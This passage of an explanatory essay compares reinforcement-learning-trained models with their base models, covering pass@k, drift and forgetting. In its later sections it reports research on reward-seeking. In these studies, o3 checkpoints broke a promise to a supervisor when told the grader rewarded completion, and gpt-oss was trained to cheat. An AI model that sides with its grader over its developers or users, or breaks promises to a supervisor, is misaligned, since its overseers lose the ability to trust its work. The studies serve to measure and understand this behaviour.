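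The tic-tac-toe experiment concerned incoherence. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and had it play against random moves. They trained it on 10,000 of its own games, then repeated the process. The table gives its average score, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, and the divergence between its play with and without the winning condition:

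| Model conditioned on winning | Score moving first | Score moving second | Divergence moving first | Divergence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose as the theory predicts, mostly in the first round. The divergence used to measure incoherence fell and then rose again. This doesn't contradict the theory, which only requires incoherence to vanish in the limit. But the results give little evidence that reduced incoherence caused the improvement, since the model also gained practice against this opponent.

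Neither problem comes from inaccurate prediction, so a larger model trained on more of the same data would still have both. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes want to keep them. A model that acts as if its later choices will be poor is less likely to attempt a long and dangerous plan. Training it on its own actions would make it more competent but would also remove that limit.

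### Ways of leaving the training distribution

Amortization can take a model away from its training distribution in several ways, and exact conditioning shares only some of them.

Both methods favor outputs that are rare under the prior, although only exact conditioning comes with the ratio bound.

Rare outputs also lead to unfamiliar situations. If the people in the training data never go near a vase, a model that gets close to one has no example of what to do next. Exact conditioning has the same problem, because the prior's probabilities are unreliable in such situations. Rejection sampling continues each unusual plan with the same base model and removes only the mistakes that the checker detects. Training can do better if it gives the model practice in the new situations, as it did with the padlock. But training covers only the situations that arise in it, and a policy that reaches unfamiliar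 situations in nearly every run depends on that practice much more than an ordinary sample from the base model does.

Only amortization introduces approximation error. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may not be able to represent the target distribution. The policy with 99% accuracy per step illustrates one possible error. A tilted distribution with the same 82% success rate would be 15.7 bits from the prior, 2.7 bits closer than the policy is. The difference comes entirely from the failures. About nine in ten of the policy's failed plans contain exactly one mistake, and each of these plans is about 8,700 times as probable as under the prior. Tilting would have made them less probable than under the prior, and exact conditioning would have excluded them. If the plan were a bridge design, a near miss might be more dangerous than an ordinary failure, because people would be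 more likely to build it.

Training also changes weights that the network uses for everything else, so its behavior may shift on prompts that the reward never covered. Neither the reward nor the checker will detect a shift there. Rejection sampling avoids this problem because it doesn't change the base model's weights.

A model's prior can drift if the model is trained on its own outputs. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, by Sam Marks, discusses systems that first learn to imitate people and then keep learning from their own attempts. Marks expects these systems to explore by trying variations on human behavior, which would give people time to notice and discourage a bad behavior before it becomes common. Repeatedly conditioning a fixed base model does not change its prior.

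The choice of target affects how fast the model drifts. When results are certain, conditioning again on the same minimum score changes nothing, since every output in the new data already meets it. A target such as "the best 5% of past attempts" rises as the model improves, so each round selects from a distribution that earlier rounds have shifted. The drift depends on selection. One commenter noted that if a model trains on its own outputs without selection or outside feedback, the updates cancel out on average.

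Marks suggests slowing the drift by always drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human examples. The effect depends on how strict the selection is. Suppose half the data is human, the rest comes from the best half of the model's own outputs, and a disaster always scores at the top. Each round then adds half of the disaster's original probability, so after twenty rounds it is 11 times as probable as at first. Without the human data, it could become about a million times as probable. But if the model's share comes from the best 5% of its outputs, the disaster becomes about ten times as probable each round, even with the human data. A one-in-a-billion disaster would reach 50% in about nine rounds if the training sets were large enough to contain it, and the human data would keep it from going higher.

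These calculations assume that a model produces each behavior in proportion to how often it appears in its data. Marks defended a similar assumption with the example of a system that stores 10,000 attempts and aims for the top 5%. If one attempt happens to succeed by cheating, it is one of 500 in the top group, and a policy that always cheated would badly misrepresent the other 499. A commenter objected that if past scores cluster around 100 and one attempt scores 10,000, the model may infer that much higher scores are possible and change its behavior at once. Marks answered that such a system imitates past attempts with the requested score rather than working out how to achieve it, and that the target comes from the stored attempts, not from the model's own estimate. This answer holds if the network learns only frequencies, but a network that can generalize from one striking example could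 change much faster. Marks proposed testing this in simple games by recording how abruptly cheating spreads.

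## How far trained models have moved beyond their base models

Training on the twenty-step plan would make a one-in-a-million success common. Real training runs may have a more modest effect, such as making the model often solve problems that the base model already solves once in fifty tries. Researchers test this by giving the base model many attempts at problems that the trained model solves in one or a few.

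### Language models with many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A test with 1,024 attempts therefore detects most successes of up to about 10 bits (p = 2^−10) and misses nearly all of those of 20 bits (p = 2^−20).

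*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward. The mathematics experiments compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained versions did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. As training continued, average success on a single attempt rose, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

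A model can also reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, and repeated attempts give it more chances to guess. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing matters less in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests, and the base models did better there too.

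A hypothetical example shows how a base model can overtake a trained model when both get more attempts. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the trained model has a 95% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 47.5% of the problems and the base model solves 5%. The base model takes the lead at 14 attempts per problem, and by 128 it has solved 99.9% of the problems, compared with 50% for the trained model.

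Conditioning on success wouldn't cause a loss of coverage, because the tilted distribution raises the odds of success by the same factor on every problem. A model that matched this distribution everywhere could never fall behind its base model, so a loss of coverage is a sign that training hasn't produced the tilted distribution.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that under certain conditions, every update that improves average success on single attempts makes some problem harder. Suppose a model chooses between two strategies without regard to the problem. One strategy solves six problems in ten, and the other solves the remaining four. If the model goes from using each strategy half the time to always using the better one, its single-attempt success rises from 50% to 60%, but it can no longer solve four problems in ten. The tradeoff disappears if one strategy is at least as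 good on every problem or, in this example, if the model learns to tell the two kinds of problem apart. The paper also shows that a trained model can get worse at some problems without the base model ever overtaking it on average.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports a milder pattern. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, success rose at small numbers of attempts, while overall success at large numbers stayed flat. The training had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the flat result, though 100 steps is a short run. Before training, the researchers had drawn 32 answers to each test problem. On 121 problems, the most common answer was wrong but the correct one appeared at least once. Training can improve single attempts on such problems just by making the correct answer more common. On another 82 problems, none of the 32 answers was correct.

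### What training has to see

Reinforcement learning can reward an action only if the model tries it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies the consequences with tasks such as opening a chest. A key usually works, but when it fails, the model should switch to a hammer. Before reinforcement learning, models that had seen enough examples assigned probabilities close to the true odds, with an average error below two percentage points. Reinforcement learning then closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy on new problems. The trained models' probabilities no longer matched the true odds, because training rewarded good choices rather than calibrated beliefs.

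When successful switches were too rare, training was worse than no training at all. The model kept earning rewards for using the key, and the small probability it had given the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half. Exact conditioning would have kept every success with the hammer, however rare. Switching after a failure had to succeed often enough across all the problems in the run, but training didn't have to include a hammer success for each chest, so practice on some problems could help with others.

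The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) turns a similar idea into a forecast. It borrows the replicator equation from population genetics, in which a trait spreads according to how common it is and how much advantage it gives. For reward, the equation becomes

rate of improvement = c × σ

where c is a constant of the training method and σ is the standard deviation of reward among several answers to the same prompt. With c fitted to a single run, predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs. This was a better forecast than pass@k alone, although pass@k still marked the level where the gains ran out.

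For the twenty-step plan with a yes-or-no reward, σ is almost always zero, because only about one in 65,536 groups of 16 attempts contains a success.

### Ways past the base model

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, so the base model isn't an absolute limit and their claim concerns realistic numbers of attempts. A problem that the base model solves once in 100,000 tries would count as unsolved in their tests, and a trained model that solved it reliably would appear to have gained a new ability. Whether an ability counts as new or merely rare therefore depends partly on how many attempts a researcher can run.

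They also found that one method, distillation, did let models solve problems that their base models couldn't. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which supplies successes that the student would otherwise have to find by chance.

Reinforcement learning may do the same if it runs long enough. Bhatnagar cites *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged training, as evidence that longer runs can teach models to solve new problems. He also cites later work in which trained models rarely solved a problem that the base model had failed on every try. These results are compatible if short runs mostly reweight existing answers, while longer runs build on answers that earlier training has made common.

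*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can extend a model's reach beyond that of its base model, using a method that controls the order of training problems. The twenty-step plan shows why the order could matter. Suppose training starts by giving the model the first nineteen right choices and leaving it only the last. The base model gets this choice right half the time and soon learns it. Training then leaves the model two choices, then three, and so on. Each stage adds only one choice that the model hasn't learned, so the first success at each stage takes about two attempts, or about 40 over all twenty stages. The model would then produce a plan that its base model has only a 0.1% chance of finding in 1,024 attempts. But this gain, like the gain from distillation, depends on outside information, because somebody had to supply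 the right choices.

### How many images is training worth?

Bhatnagar measured the same tradeoff for image generators in late 2026. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the trained version had learned from an automatic score for whether an image shows the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. Both models generated images for 398 new prompts, which were worded like the training prompts but had harder combinations or unfamiliar objects. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges passed it.

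By this standard, a single image from the trained model was correct for 68.0% of the prompts, and a single image from the base model for 41.2%. A perfect picker, which finds a correct image whenever there is one, needed about 7.5 base-model images to match one from the trained model (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). Bhatnagar calls this number the exchange rate. Training was therefore equivalent to about 2.9 bits of selection (log₂ 7.5). For comparison, a policy that completes the twenty-step plan 82% of the time is equivalent to about 1.8 million draws, or 20.8 bits.

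The average of 2.9 bits hides a large difference between prompts. About a fifth of them asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another. In a separate test, people looked through up to eight base images for a correct one:

| Prompts | Number | Correct base image found | One trained image correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 398 | 79.1%, among 8 images | 79.1% |
| No position | 319 | 76.2%, among 3 images | 75.9% |
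| Position | 79 | 51.9%, among 8 images | 92.4% |

Training was therefore worth about three images on most prompts and far more than eight on those about position. The same two models would have had a higher exchange rate on a set with more position prompts. One person judged the base images for each prompt in sequence, which may have favored the base model somewhat, but Bhatnagar's other human checks showed the same split between position prompts and the rest.

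When each model had up to 128 attempts per prompt, both solved 362 prompts and both failed on 13. The trained model alone solved 20, and the base model alone solved 3. Bhatnagar then gave the base model a total of 1,024 attempts at each of those 20 prompts, and it solved ten, though it succeeded only about once in several hundred images. Eight of the ten prompts it still failed combined a position with unusual colors, as in "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

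If a prompt produces no correct image in 1,024 attempts, its success rate is probably below one in 340, at 95% confidence. A correct image would then be worth at least 8.4 bits, nearly three times the average exchange rate. But people checked only the images the automatic judges passed, so the base model may have solved more than ten prompts.

According to the automatic judges, the trained model's lead shrank from 26.8 percentage points with one image to 11.8 with 32, but unlike in Yue and colleagues' results, the base model never overtook it in that range. Training also made the images less varied. By one measure, 32 images for the same prompt amounted to 3.1 clearly different ones from the trained model and 4.3 from the base model.

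The study's results can also be used to test the tilted distribution, which predicts the same increase in log-odds for every prompt. The average increase was 1.80, which multiplies the odds of success by six. But sampling noise couldn't explain 69% of the variation between prompts, and the increase was larger where the base model was weak. An increase of 1.80 on every prompt would have made 61.5% of the trained model's images correct, but 68.0% were. Training therefore did more to this model than reweight its outputs uniformly by reward.

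Most of the change came early in the process of removing noise. On 33 prompts where training had helped a lot, Bhatnagar let the trained model take the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model finish. The resulting images kept 89% of the improvement, compared with only 30% when the order was reversed. The early steps set an image's coarse layout, so the trained model seems to start with better layouts instead of repairing images that were almost right. A sampler that selected among partial images would have to identify a good layout while the image was still almost entirely noise.

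### Pickers and the cost of training

Bhatnagar used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to choose the best of 16 images from the base model. The 16 images included a correct one for 75.6% of the prompts, but the vision-language model chose a correct one for only 58.8%. This was 9.3 points lower than the result for a single image from the trained model.

When people judged the selected images, the gap was only 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another. The judge that resembled the training reward had overstated the gap by rejecting more of the base model's correct images. The judge that resembled the picker showed no gap because it passed 34.7% of the wrong images the picker had chosen. Its errors overlapped with the picker's, so it was least reliable on the images the picker selected.

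Training can still save computation when the base model could do the job. Drawing 16 images and choosing the best (best-of-16) takes 28.7 seconds on the graphics processor used in the study, 16.4 times as long as drawing one image from the trained model. Each 1,000 GPU-hours of training therefore takes about 134,000 prompts to save as much computation as it used. The owner of the training code reported using about 2,000 GPU-hours, which raises the figure to 267,000 prompts. A newer method might need only 36,000. For a service that handles fewer prompts, best-of-16 takes less computation overall and does about as well on prompts that don't involve position.

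### Long proofs and the supposed ceiling

The tests so far involve short problems and at most a few thousand attempts. AI systems have proved long-open theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A base model almost certainly couldn't write such a proof in a thousand independent attempts, so its pass@1,024 is not an upper bound on what a complete system can do.

But we can't tell from a new proof alone how much of that reach came from training. A perfect step checker cut the search for the twenty-step plan from about a million complete drafts to 40 single-step draws without changing the base model's weights. Similarly, a base model could fail every practical pass@k test and still find a proof with the help of a good step checker.

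Researchers could isolate the contribution of training by running the base and trained models with the same search, checker and computing budget. If only the trained model succeeded, training would have supplied something that the search couldn't. They could also remove the search and count how many complete drafts each model needed. Yue and colleagues' claim concerns independent attempts by models with a particular kind of training, so it is compatible with a system that reaches much further by checking partial work or learning from easier theorems.

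### Forgetting

A model that moves far from its base model on one task may lose other abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of example answers. The two methods reached similar performance on new tasks, but reinforcement learning preserved earlier knowledge and skills much better.

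The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the new model and the base model, measured on the new task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, which means that differences in KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. This is useful because developers can measure the divergence without testing every older skill.

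Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training samples. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the current model and makes the good ones more likely, so it tends to settle on a solution close to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model toward whatever solution its examples contain, however unusual that solution was under the prior.

Even the solution closest to the base model can be far from it when the task is hard, as the 20 bits for the twenty-step plan show. Reinforcement learning appears to stay closer to the base model than imitation does, but not as close as best-of-N selection, which used much less KL divergence for a similar improvement in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Tests of forgetting measure what a model can still do, so they could miss a change in how it uses its old skills.

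### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looks for one such change. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to work out what the grader scoring its outputs will reward. Both kinds of model act the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, so counting correct answers cannot distinguish them.

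To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They used documents instead of a prompt because a model might disbelieve an implausible claim in its prompt or recognize it as a test.

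They applied this method to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the two copies is more informative than either copy's rate, because the documents themselves may have drawn attention to honesty. On the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise less often than before.

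The model also became more sensitive to the grader on harmless questions of coding style. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints increasingly favored the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed little during training. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were only more responsive to any new document. The comparison is between stages of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure how far either checkpoint had moved from the original base model.

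Training the openly available model gpt-oss-120b to cheat increased its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The attempt was a course project on a different model with a different training history, so it doesn't refute the findings for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

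### Why traits spread

A trait can become more common without being directly rewarded if it tends to occur in outputs that score well. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are written to please the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. Conditioning on success raises the trait's share to 14.3%. After ten rounds of conditioning and retraining, the share reaches 86.5%, although each round multiplies the trait's odds by only 1.5.

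*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s(x) measure how strongly output x shows a trait, and let w(x) be the output's new probability divided by its old one. The change in the average trait is then

change = covariance of w(x) and s(x)

with the covariance taken over the old distribution. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits that went along with high reward increased and those that went along with low reward decreased, even though the reward never referred to them. The equation also shows a limit of reweighting. If no output shows a trait, s(x) is zero everywhere, so the covariance is zero and the trait can't appear. A neural network can still acquire it by generalizing from other changes.

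Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Developers could then address the cause of an unwanted trait instead of only penalizing its symptoms. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. In the simpler mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can likewise make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, even when it is very rare at first.

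A model can succeed at many kinds of task through a separate good habit for each, or through one general strategy of working out what the grader wants. These explanations compete much as honest success competes with a hostile AI that can meet any condition. Suppose each habit has an independent prior probability of 1/8, or 3 bits, and the general strategy, which does well at everything, has a prior probability of 2^-30, or 30 bits. Conditioning on success at five kinds of task makes the separate habits the more likely explanation, because they total 15 bits. At ten kinds, the two explanations are equally likely. At twenty, the habits total 60 bits, and the general strategy is about a billion times as likely.

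The same arithmetic would favor a general disposition to do what the user wants, if that also earned high reward everywhere. Which of the two spreads depends on how common each was at the start and how often the grader rewards something the user didn't want, not on variety alone. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI have begun to study whether developers can use this spread. They train models on realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education that call for traits like truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, to see whether those traits carry over to situations that training never covered.
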